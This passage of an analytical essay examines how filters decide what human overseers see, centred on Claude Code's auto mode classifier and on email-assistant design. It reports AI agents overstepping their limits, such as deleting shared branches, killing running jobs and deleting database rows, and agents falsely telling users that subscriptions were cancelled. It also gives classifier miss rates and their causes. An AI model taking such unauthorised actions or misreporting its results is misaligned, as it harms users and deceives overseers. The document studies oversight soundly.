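Suppose Tom, a developer at Ana's company, has an AI agent rewrite the program that sends invoices. The agent reads files, edits code and runs commands, and it asks Tom's permission before any step that could change something. He reads the first ten requests carefully, and all are harmless. By the hundredth, he is pressing "approve" while talking to a colleague, and he may not notice that the next request would delete the customers' addresses.

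Developers call this loss of attention *approval fatigue*. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that tedium is only part of the cause. Tom is trying to get his own work done while he judges the agent's, and the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than he can read them. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, a habit called automation bias. Several agents working together would make all this worse. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) examine failures including oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene.

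A second AI system could read the requests first and decide which ones Tom needs to see. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a feature like this called auto mode.

### How auto mode works

Claude Code used to ask permission for every file it wrote and every command it ran. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says this default was safe but stopped people from starting a large task and walking away. Many users had stopped reading the requests or had found ways to avoid them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules letting some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts switched off, so a filter would add review to sessions that had none.

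Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains which actions go to a classifier, a second AI model, and which go ahead without it. Reading and searching files can't change anything, so those actions go ahead. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can inspect and undo them later. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, go to the classifier.

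The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because Anthropic didn't want the agent to be able to talk it into a bad decision. It has to work out what the command would actually do and whether the user authorised it. More than twenty rules tell it what to block by default. They cover actions that:

- destroy data or send it outside the organisation;
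- weaken security, for instance by turning off logging;
- rely on code or services that the agent has no reason to trust;
- skip a review or interfere with other people's work.

One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code), and the agent began deleting branches on a shared server. Auto mode is meant to block this, since the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

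The check has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage considers the same evidence more slowly and can let the action through. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, adding the second stage raised the share of misses from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms, which is a value judgement, as is any choice of threshold. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, the choice would be right only if a miss did less than about 780 times as much harm as a needless block.

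When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed, or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. The user can write rules that forbid certain actions or always require a person to approve them, and Anthropic says these apply before the classifier does. The classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside service, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

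In auto mode, Tom gets fewer permission requests and probably also fewer clarifying questions, such as "Did you mean last year's invoices too?" Anthropic's *Permission modes* says that the mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, though Claude still asks them when the user's instructions rely on it doing so.

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. In late October, Anthropic began extending it to most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which is not an Anthropic publication. The handbook lists exceptions that still start in manual mode, including scripted runs and the configuration for American health-privacy law.

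### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic found that users approved 97% of single permission requests but rejected 39% of Claude's plans. The high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users were careless, because if 999 in 1,000 requests were harmless, a perfectly attentive overseer would approve 99.9% of them. The rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage more when questions are larger and less frequent. But people may reject a plan because they dislike its design, so the rate doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

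A better test used 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked through a coding study in a test environment, and at some point a single permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing dangerous would have run whatever they answered. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier stopped 89% of the same ones. Anthropic's counts give the full comparison:

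| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

If the testers had reviewed everything the classifier let through, they would have caught six more commands out of 116. The share of dangerous commands they stopped also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

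Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each one for how serious the harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

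These are large differences, and I can't see a way to explain the tester result away entirely.

The gap is too wide. But Anthropic was studying its own product, and it benefits when customers let agents run for longer. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Tom does. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

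The comparison of real sessions is weaker. Users chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so the manual sessions may have involved riskier work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If people ran 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 260 automatic ones, then 6.3% and 2.4% would both come to about six serious cases. The grading model could also make the same mistakes as the classifier about what users had authorised, in which case auto mode would look safer than it is.

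Those mistakes account for most of the misses among the 52 earlier cases that Anthropic examined. The classifier usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised. For instance, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes), it treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history. The 17% figure is imprecise because it is based on only 52 cases, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

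### What outsiders have found

There is little independent evidence. In April, Ji, Li and colleagues ran what they describe as the first independent evaluation, reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), using tasks that deliberately left unclear what the user had authorised. An online summary by OwnYourAI, also titled *Measuring the Permission Gate*, reports that the study covered 253 actions that changed something and that auto mode missed 81% of those it should have stopped, largely because file edits never went to the classifier.

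The 81% figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, since the two measure different things. Ji and colleagues chose ambiguous cases on purpose, and their rate includes actions that auto mode allows without checking. How serious it is to miss an edit inside the project folder depends partly on whether someone reviews it afterwards. The test also came four months before auto mode became the default, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since. Still, the figure is a useful warning that a system can miss a lot even if its classifier is accurate about the actions it checks.

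*Shall We Approve?* (October 2026) compares several approval systems, including auto mode, but it runs auto mode's classifier on a different model, gpt-5.6-luna, so its results don't measure how the product performs as Anthropic ships it. The developer Willison (2026) said he would love to believe the security results in Anthropic's August post but wanted more independent confirmation. That seems the right attitude to the other results too.

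### How much should reach the overseer?

If people miss more as requests pile up, sending them more requests could make an agent less safe. Turan (2026) models this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. In the model, software called a guard gives each of an agent's actions a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a human reviewer.

Turan tested the guard on 125 actions, most of them chosen to be difficult, and assigned a penalty to each kind of error: 50 units for letting one of the worst actions run, 5 for letting through an action that merely needed approval, and 1 for bothering the reviewer with a safe one. If the reviewer never tires, sending them almost everything gives the lowest total penalty, because the guard can't reliably separate the safe actions from the dangerous ones.

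The model then lets the reviewer tire. The chance that they catch a dangerous action is:

chance of catching it = 1 − 0.02 × (requests reviewed so far − capacity)

The reviewer's probability of catching a dangerous action is 1 until the reviewer reaches capacity, and it never falls below 0.2. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests, has an even chance of catching one at the fiftieth, and catches only one in five from the sixty-fifth onwards. The guard may let a dangerous action run, or a tired reviewer may approve it. Sending more requests to the reviewer reduces the first kind of error and increases the second.

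| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send | Danger getting through at that share | Danger getting through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, safety is greatest when the guard holds some requests back from the reviewer. Turan says plainly that this result follows from the fatigue he assumed, which he did not measure. Anthropic's testers give the general idea some support, since their catch rate fell from about 17% to 5%. But they fit the model badly, because their rate was low from the start, while Turan's fresh reviewer catches everything.

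The 64% figure is not a target for ordinary work either. Turan labelled 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or blocking, so a perfect guard would have sent 66% of them to a person. Nearly all of Tom's requests are harmless, so the safest share for them would presumably be much lower. Unlike Turan's guard, auto mode can also block an action without asking anybody.

Turan also found that simulated reviewers disagreed about which actions were dangerous. He had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, and asked each to label the same 125 actions. On Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.52, which researchers usually call moderate. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45.

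Simulated reviewers may disagree more or less than real ones, and instructing them to be cautious or pragmatic almost guaranteed some disagreement. But Tom and his company's security officer could easily differ in the same way about installing an unfamiliar software package. The testers' commands were clearly dangerous, so the classifier's 89% is weak evidence of how it would perform in cases like that, where someone first has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

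### From catching more to deciding what people see

If the classifier stops far more dangerous commands than people do, that is an excellent reason to have it check every command, but a weaker reason to let it decide what Tom sees. It could block the dangerous commands and still let Tom see the others. Keeping those from him is justified only if showing them would do more harm than good.

Approval fatigue supports that claim for a stream of hundreds of requests. But the tester study compared the classifier with people who had to answer every request. It didn't test people who got only three requests a day, chosen because the classifier's confidence was low. Those people might do much better than 13.6%.

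Tom has reasons to look besides preventing disaster. He might notice that the agent has misunderstood the tax rules, or that it is spending the afternoon on a part of the program nobody uses, and no block rule covers wasted work. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who uses auto mode for long tasks but switches out of it when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him, so that he can read each review before it goes out. He seems to want a say in what the agent does in his name, whether or not it is dangerous.

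### Protecting other people

Auto mode is only slightly paternalistic towards Tom, if at all. It spares him interruptions and may save his files, but Claude Code tells him that it is on, and he can switch it off with a keystroke. Most of what the classifier protects belongs to others. In one incident inside Anthropic, an agent tried to kill about two thousand machines' worth of running software and queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of chips. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

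The customers are in a similar position to the defendant in a jury trial, who has more at stake in the evidence than the jurors do. If showing Tom every request makes him more likely to let the agent delete the customers' addresses, his wish to see everything matters little compared with their interest in keeping that data safe.

Tom's wish to see less doesn't settle the matter either. Whether leaving a default switched on counts as consent mattered a great deal for Ana's inbox, but it matters less here because Tom can't consent on the customers' behalf. The customers would want whichever arrangement is least likely to lose their addresses. For a command that deletes customer records, that probably means having the classifier check it and a rule bring it to Tom even if the classifier approves. The extra request would take him perhaps a minute.

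### Answering for unseen actions

Suppose the classifier lets the deletion through. Tom's manager asks why he allowed it, and he truthfully says he never saw it. It seems unfair to blame him for a decision he had no chance to make, but it would be alarming if nobody were responsible.

We hold people responsible for work they delegate. A head nurse answers for whom she assigns, what instructions they get and whether she checks on them, even though she doesn't watch every injection. Tom could likewise answer for using auto mode on this task, for the rules he set, and for ignoring any warning signs. Anthropic warns users that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety and shouldn't replace review on sensitive operations. If Tom read that and still used auto mode on the only copy of the customer records, he can't put all the blame on the classifier.

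This is fair only if Tom made the choice himself. Administrators can set the mode for a whole organisation, and Garner Health, an Anthropic customer, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. If Tom's company had done that without telling him what the classifier tends to miss, it should be held responsible for most of the consequences. Anthropic should be held responsible for some of them too, because it chose the default and knows the error rates best.

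Manual approval doesn't assign responsibility any better. Tom is easy to blame because there is a record that he approved the deletion. But if it was his hundred-and-first request of the day, the record makes his approval look more deliberate than it was and didn't help the customers.

### Keeping the skill

An overseer who rarely sees what an agent does may lose the ability to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues trace this worry to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, but the operator still has to take over when a case is too hard for the machine.

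Auto mode returns to manual approval after the classifier has blocked the agent three times in a row, which means something unusual is going on. Tom, who may have been away for two hours, has to work out what the agent was attempting and why each attempt was blocked. According to an April 2026 page on Claude Almanac, an unofficial site, approving the action switches auto mode back on, so he can easily avoid that work by approving it.

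Some evidence suggests that skills fade in this way, although it comes from people who weren't supervising AI agents. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes financial professionals who reported knowing less about their customers, and less about how to work without AI, as they relied on it more. Auditors who had mostly used support systems did worse at audit tasks than others with similar experience. Students who reviewed each other's work with an AI tool wrote shorter and more generic comments once the researchers took it away, although that study was too short to measure a lasting loss.

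Mitchell and colleagues consider the reply that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise partway through a long plan. This is a real difference, but we can't infer from it how fast or how far skill declines.

A better reply is that manual approval doesn't preserve the skill either. Someone who approves 97% of requests with a glance isn't practising judgement. Mitchell and colleagues themselves say that overseeing an agent wears down the abilities needed to oversee it. This is at least as strong an argument against asking Tom about everything as against filtering. They recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted work. Tom's company could do both while leaving auto mode on, though it would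 lose some of the time the agent saves.

Some loss of skill may also be acceptable. Buijsman and colleagues suggest that a programmer who gets worse at writing code alone may have no reason to complain if he produces better code with an assistant. They worry more about people losing the ability to make decisions. Tom probably doesn't need to remember how to write a database command, but he can't oversee an agent well if he can no longer tell what a command would delete.

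### Misses that nobody sees

Claude Almanac says that blocked actions appear in a list called "Recently denied", where the user can retry them with manual approval. Tom can check this list to see whether the classifier is too strict. But if the classifier wrongly allows a dangerous command, that command looks like all the others that ran, and he learns of the mistake when a customer complains.

Buijsman and colleagues think that missing warning signs are a general weakness of AI systems. A radiologist can see that a patient hasn't held their breath and knows the scan will be unreliable. AI systems seldom give their users a comparable sign, so users must rely on general claims about accuracy. For Tom, these are figures like 89% and 17%, and he can't work out from either whether today's task is one the classifier handles badly.

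Even Anthropic's own test couldn't include dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because its 52 real cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. Those unnoticed actions might be the hardest for the classifier to catch as well.

A fair reply is that Tom's own misses are just as invisible, because when he approves a dangerous command without reading it, he doesn't know he has made a mistake. A company that runs one classifier over many sessions can at least measure the classifier's errors and correct them for everybody, which it can't do for tired developers one at a time.

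But a shared classifier also repeats its errors for everybody. A thousand developers mostly have lapses at different moments and over different commands, whereas a classifier that misreads "clean up" as permission to delete may do so for all of them on the same day. The classifier is itself a Claude model by default, so it may also misread an instruction in the same way as the agent it checks. Somebody, not necessarily Tom, therefore has to look at a sample of what the classifier allowed.

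### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require human oversight of some AI systems. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. It is addressed to the companies that provide these systems, who must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

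- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or bring it to a safe stop.

A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules set out what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they can realistically do it at each decision.

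These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Tom's coding agent is probably not high-risk in this sense, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to it on either date.

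Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every action of a high-risk system, so it leaves room for a filter. A filter that sent an overseer the twenty most doubtful cases a day might help a provider comply, since the law requires effective oversight and specifically mentions over-reliance. But it would be hard to say that overseers can monitor a system for anomalies if they don't know a filter is removing some of them, or can't see what it removed.

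The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. A filter could rank the matches, but it couldn't replace either person's confirmation.

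## Designs that protect and designs that leave the choice with the person

The EU AI Act contains very little about how an ordinary email assistant should treat Ana's messages, so much depends on how the deployer designs it. In a *protective design*, the intermediary or its deployer decides what to spare her. In an *autonomy-respecting design*, she knows that the assistant holds messages back, can access them, and sets the rules or can change them. Both designs could run on the same software and make the same mistakes about which messages matter.

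### Six questions about a filter

Few real products belong wholly to either kind, so it helps to ask about their features separately:

1. Does the recipient know that the filter held something back?
2. Can they reach it?
3. Who sets the costs and thresholds?
4. Can the recipient end a delay?
5. Can they contest a decision?
6. Does anyone check what the filter withheld?

Ana's knowledge of what the filter is holding back matters most, because without it she can't use the other protections or a right to make the final decision. A daily count of held messages is almost useless to her, while a notice such as "one message from your aunt" is probably enough.

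Being able to reach a message and being able to end a delay usually go together, but not always. If the clinic itself holds the report until five o'clock, Ana's assistant can show her the notice at two, but she still can't open the report.

Contesting a decision also involves changing the rule behind it. If Ana drags the warning about her failed payment out of the newsletter folder, the rule that put it there may still apply tomorrow. Sometimes people can only change a rule together. *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) compares the history of spam filters with that of ad blockers. Volunteers kept the main ad-blocking list in public. Anyone who disliked an entry could argue about it or copy the list and change it, though some wrong entries stayed for weeks or months. Spam filters made inboxes much better, but people lost the organised capacity to challenge how the filters work.

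Ana's three messages might fare like this:

| | Protective design | Autonomy-respecting design |
|---|---|---|
| Newsletter | The assistant hides it. Ana misses the issue about her failed payment. | It goes to a folder she chose, and the six o'clock digest gives its subject line. |
| Colleague's question | The assistant holds it until morning so that she can rest. | It falls below her threshold for an alert, so she sees it in the digest at six and can still answer tonight. |
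| Clinic's notice | The assistant holds it until the doctor has called at five. | At two she sees that a result is ready and that the doctor will call at five. She opens it or waits. |

Designs that leave the choice with the person aren't better in every respect. Ana might open the report at two and spend three miserable hours misreading it. If she had set her digest for ten at night, her own choice would have made her miss her colleague's deadline.

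### Folders and digests

A folder of held messages that Ana can browse requires no attention until she opens it. Skimming thirty subject lines at two seconds each then takes a minute. But she may never open it, in which case it does little more for her than a protective design would.

A digest, which lists the held messages at fixed times, gives Ana a reason to look at them. It also disrupts her less than separate alerts. Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research reveals the cognitive cost of smartphone notifications*, reports a study in which a single notification disrupted people's concentration for about seven seconds. At that rate, thirty alerts would disrupt Ana's concentration for three and a half minutes in total, while one digest would disrupt it for seven seconds plus the minute she spends skimming. The seven seconds don't include time spent reading a message or worrying about it,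 and she could spend the whole afternoon worrying about the clinic's notice.

*Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with a similar arrangement on phones. In the study, 237 people in India installed an app that controlled when their notifications arrived. After an ordinary week, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of four schedules for two weeks: notifications as usual, once an hour, three times a day (at 9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m.), or never. Participants knew their schedule, could open any app to look for messages, and filled in a survey each evening.

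Hourly batches made almost no difference. The other two schedules differed from the usual one as follows, in standard deviations:

| | Three batches a day | No notifications |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | −0.65 | +0.10 |
| Stress | −0.56 | +0.07 |
| Feeling productive | +0.58 | +0.23 |
| Anxiety | +0.17 | +0.56 |
| Feeling of missing important notifications | +0.68 | +0.53 |

For the group without notifications, only the last two differences were statistically significant. This group is the most relevant to filters because its members had roughly what a silent folder offers. They could open any message but got no sign that one had arrived. They felt less interrupted than usual but no more attentive, and they were more anxious, so access alone apparently wasn't enough to put them at ease.

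Fear of missing out can't fully explain why people who received no notifications were more anxious, as Fitz and colleagues suggest. People who received three batches a day felt at least as strongly that they were missing important notifications, but they weren't significantly more anxious than people who received notifications as usual. Perhaps knowing when the next batch will come helps.

The experiment doesn't clearly favour either kind of design. The app didn't let participants change its settings. In an earlier study, people who silenced their own phones and could reverse that choice did become more attentive. Fitz and colleagues take the contrast as a warning against paternalistic interventions. But their imposed schedule of three batches improved well-being more than the self-managed silence had. Participants also didn't report noticing the benefits, so people left to choose might not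 pick the schedule that suits them.

These are self-reports over two weeks, and 31% of those who started the study completed too few surveys to be included. The researchers also compared more than two dozen outcomes without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of the smaller effects are probably due to chance.

A digest suits messages that lose value slowly. If Ana's colleague wrote at half past three, a nine o'clock batch would deliver his question five and a half hours later, possibly after the client's deadline. So urgent messages need a way to skip the digest, which brings back the problem of setting a threshold.

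### Naming the kind of news

The assistant can tell Ana what kind of message it is holding without revealing the content. A notice such as "A result from the clinic is ready" interrupts her only once, or takes up one line of a digest.

Software for content moderators, who check images that people post online, sometimes blurs each image and lets the moderator uncover as much as the job requires. For *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) hired online workers to act as moderators. Each worker classified nine images: three sexual, three violent and three harmless. Some saw the images unblurred, and others saw a moderate or strong blur they couldn't remove. The rest saw a strong blur they could reduce with a slider, by clicking on small areas, or by moving the mouse over them.

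The moderate fixed blur lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and the strong one by about 27. Workers who could uncover areas by moving the mouse over them were as accurate as those who saw everything, and no slower. Only 18% of them said they would feel emotionally drained by such work, compared with 40% of those who saw the images unblurred. Among workers who had to click to uncover areas, 51% said so, more than among those with no blurring at all, perhaps because uncovering an image took so many clicks.

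Judging by the percentages, the groups probably had only a few dozen people each, and participants were imagining the work as a career after doing it for about fourteen minutes. Das and colleagues also describe an earlier trial at Google in which blurring irritated professional moderators even though they could lift it by hovering over an image.

Newer experiments suggest that blurring itself may not protect viewers. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka and Takarangi, 2026) reports two preregistered studies. In one, 309 mock moderators were randomly assigned to see disturbing images blurred, in grey, or unmodified. In the other, 365 people chose the format themselves, picking blurred images only 14% of the time and grey ones 16%. Neither blur nor grey reduced anxiety, low mood or intrusive memories of the images, even for people who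 had chosen those formats. The researchers suggest that participants may have imagined what they couldn't see. Viewers couldn't remove the blur, so the studies don't test a cover that the viewer can lift.

Ana could do the same with a notice from the clinic. Critics of such notices say that they alarm people as much as the news would, and sometimes more, since the news might be good. How much a notice should alarm her depends on the rule behind it. Suppose one in ten of the clinic's results is serious. If the assistant holds back 90% of the serious results and 5% of the harmless ones, then learning that it is holding one raises the chance of a serious result from 10% to 67%:

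0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.09 / 0.135 = 0.67

If the assistant treats every result from the clinic alike, the same notice leaves the chance of bad news at 10%. So an assistant that discloses what it holds should hold messages by kind, such as all results or everything from her family's solicitor. If it holds them by how bad they are, the notice reveals that the news is bad.

*Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023) mentions research suggesting that people engage less with disturbing content when the warning screen gives more detail. If Ana reads "upsetting family news", she may leave the message until after the weekend and miss the chance to visit her uncle on Saturday. The notice should therefore include any deadline. For example, "Your aunt has written and hopes to hear from you by Saturday" gives Ana the deadline without revealing the illness.

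### Letting the recipient set the threshold

Ana can't put a number on how much an hour's delay matters, but she would find it easier to choose among three settings if the assistant showed her which of last week's messages would have interrupted her at each one. The choice would take perhaps five minutes.

Such controls can do less than they seem to. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transparent and Controllable Recommendation Filtering via Multimodal Multi-Agent Collaboration*, built a filter for social media feeds that does well on most of the six questions. Users describe in their own words what they want to avoid and approve the rule the software drafts. The system records why it blocked each post, and if a user appeals, it proposes a narrower rule, such as one that allows satire. The researchers wanted to prevent a common mistake, in which a filter meant to block anxiety-inducing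 technology advertising also blocks a useful article about technology. On 473 deliberately confusing posts, their system blocked 74% fewer harmless ones than a text-only filter did. Nineteen people also used it for a week.

Users can also move sliders to adjust the profile the system keeps of their interests. Zhang and colleagues describe this control as absolute and persistent, but by their own formula each update keeps only 65% of the adjustment, so about 12% remains after five updates. They designed it this way so that a passing mood wouldn't shape the feed permanently. That is reasonable, but the same decay is wrong for a user who chose her setting carefully, because her old feed will gradually return without her knowing why. A deployer who wants sliders to fade should tell users and let them fix their settings in place.

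### Asking when uncertain

An assistant can ask the user when it isn't sure about a message. *The Privacy Guardian Agent* (Freiberger, 2026) proposes this for the pop-ups websites use to ask permission to track visitors. The agent would build a profile of how much a user cares about privacy and answer routine requests itself. It would pass unclear or high-risk requests to the user and explain what is uncertain and why it matters. Users could read the agent's reasons for every past decision and overrule it. If even the minimum consent carried an unacceptable risk, the agent would suggest a different site.

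It is an untested proposal, and Freiberger points out some of its problems. The agent needs a detailed record of the user's habits, which is a privacy risk, and a company could bend the agent to serve its own interests. Even an agent built in good faith could still miss things, because it asks only when it recognises that it is uncertain. If Ana's assistant is confident that the clinic's message is a routine appointment reminder, it won't ask her about it.

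A model's uncertainty may not be a good guide to where people should look. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026), a paper on tools for supervising coding agents, cites an experiment on two ways of highlighting generated text. People made faster and more targeted edits when the highlights marked words they were likely to need to change, but not when the highlights marked words to which the model gave a low probability.

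Telling an assistant to ask may also change little. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tested the instructions "Ask when unsure" and "Don't bother the user" on two fairly small open models acting as personal agents. Neither instruction changed the number of questions by more than 0.3 per task. The first raised the models' success scores by 3 and 4 points, which wasn't statistically significant, while the second lowered both scores by a statistically significant 4 points. Larger models may follow such instructions better, but a deployer that wants the assistant to ask about medical messages would do well to write a fixed rule that triggers those questions.

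Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, give another reason for this. They read the code of twelve open-source projects for AI companions and assistants, and found that whether a limit on an agent holds depends on whether it is enforced in code or only stated in a prompt. Users can't tell which from talking to the agent. Ana's assistant could promise never to hold back a message from her father, but she would have no way of knowing whether any code enforced that promise.

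### Checking a sample of what the filter withheld

The mechanisms so far all rely on the filter to identify a message that might matter, or on Ana to spot it in a list. A random sample can find mistakes that both missed.

Suppose the assistant holds 1,000 messages in a month and 1% of them, or ten, mattered. Ana opens 50 chosen at random. She finds nothing only if all ten important messages are among the 950 she didn't open:

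950/1000 × 949/999 × … × 941/991 = 0.60

So she has about a 40% chance of finding at least one. To raise that to 95%, she would have to open about 260 messages. At twenty seconds each, the 50 take her 17 minutes and the 260 would take nearly an hour and a half.

Finding no mistakes in one sample is only weak evidence that the assistant is filtering well. Even if thirty of the 1,000 messages had mattered, a check of 50 would miss all thirty about one time in five. Repeated checks give stronger evidence. If Ana checks 50 messages every month and the assistant doesn't change, she has about a 95% chance of finding a mistake within six months.

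She could improve her odds by checking the messages that scored closest to her threshold, where mistakes are likely. If eight of the ten important messages were among the closest 200, opening 50 of those 200 would find at least one of the eight 90% of the time. She should still keep the random sample, because if the assistant scores every notice from the clinic far below the threshold, only a random check could find them.

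Samples are much more useful when many people pool their results. If 10,000 users each checked five held messages and reported how many mattered, the company would have 50,000 results. If the true rate were 1%, the company could estimate it to within about a tenth of a percentage point without reading anyone's mail. Each user would spend under two minutes. One person's sample can't measure how often messages are mistakenly held for users as a whole. The pooled results could, though they might hide a group for whom the filter works badly.

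A message may be weeks old by the time Ana finds it in a sample. Checking samples improves the filter, but it doesn't help the colleague who needed an answer the night they sent the message.

The sample should also come from a complete record kept by ordinary code, not from the assistant's own account of what it held. In one part of *SovereignPA-Bench*, agents tried to cancel subscriptions on websites that put obstacles in the way. In 184 of 440 attempts that ended without a cancellation, the agents told the user that the subscription had ended. Most of those false reports came from one very small model, but several larger ones made some too.

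### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, already gives people some of this control over social media. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main criteria that decide what they recommend and why some count for more than others. A platform that offers several ways of ordering a feed must let users switch between them at any time, using a control that is easy to reach within the feed. Article 38 requires the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one option that isn't based on *profiling*, the use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests or behaviour.

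These rules answer only some of the six questions. Article 27 entitles a user to know how the ranking works in general, but not which posts it ranked too low for her to see. The option without profiling might show the newest or most popular posts first, and she might not choose either. The rules cover only platforms that spread information to the public, so they don't apply to how an assistant sorts Ana's private email.

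An option also does little for people if the app doesn't remember their choice. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to make the feed without profiling easier to find on Facebook and Instagram. The court also told Meta to stop returning Dutch users to the profiled feed when they reopened the app.

It is plausible that people use controls that save them trouble today and neglect those that protect them from something they may never notice. Feng and colleagues cite research in which smart speaker owners made little use of the mute button or the recordings they could review. The mock moderators seldom chose blurred or grey images. Many Claude Code users, however, had written rules to spare themselves permission prompts. None of these people were choosing a feed, so the pattern may not carry over to feeds.

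Many people also say they would rather hand the work over to an AI. Xu and Li (2026), in *From Fragmentation to Integration*, showed 116 Americans storyboards of nine AI agents that could manage their privacy. The three agents that participants liked most did half or all of the work by themselves, and participants trusted the AI's accuracy more than their own efforts. Those three agents cleaned up information that people had already shared, such as old posts, so the result doesn't show that people would let an agent decide which messages they receive.

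If few people change a default, it determines what nearly everyone sees, and a deployer can't excuse a bad one by pointing to the settings page. The deployer could at least ask new users about the few kinds of message that are harmful to miss, such as those about health, family and money. A control that few people use can still be worth having, as it would be for patients who would rather wait for their test results.

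### Whether disclosure brings the burden back

Designs that respect autonomy can return the work Ana wanted to get rid of, and some existing products do. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents tend either to give users a lot of control and interrupt them constantly, or to leave them alone but give them little control and little idea of what the agent is doing. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 25.2% of software practitioners said that their attention to permission requests was limited or had declined. One interviewee felt that following an agent too closely had turned them into "more of a maintainer of AI".

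But disclosure doesn't require an alert for every message. On a typical day, Ana might spend a minute skimming a digest with one line for each of thirty messages, ten seconds reading a notice from the clinic, twenty seconds answering a question from the assistant, and forty seconds opening two randomly chosen messages. These times are guesses, but they add up to a little over two minutes. Spending twenty seconds on each of the thirty messages would take ten minutes.

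Feng and colleagues propose "protective visibility", in which an agent shows its user the records it keeps about them and its actions that affect the outside world, but not everything else it does. With an email assistant designed this way, Ana would see that it had noted "avoids messages from her family" and that it had declined an invitation in her name, but not that it had reordered advertisements. The note about her family is especially worth showing because it could lead the assistant to hide messages for years, and she could correct it in a few seconds.

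If the assistant decides what concerns her, it could misjudge that as easily as it misjudges a message, so the list of what it must always show should be short, fixed and written in advance.

### People who need more protection

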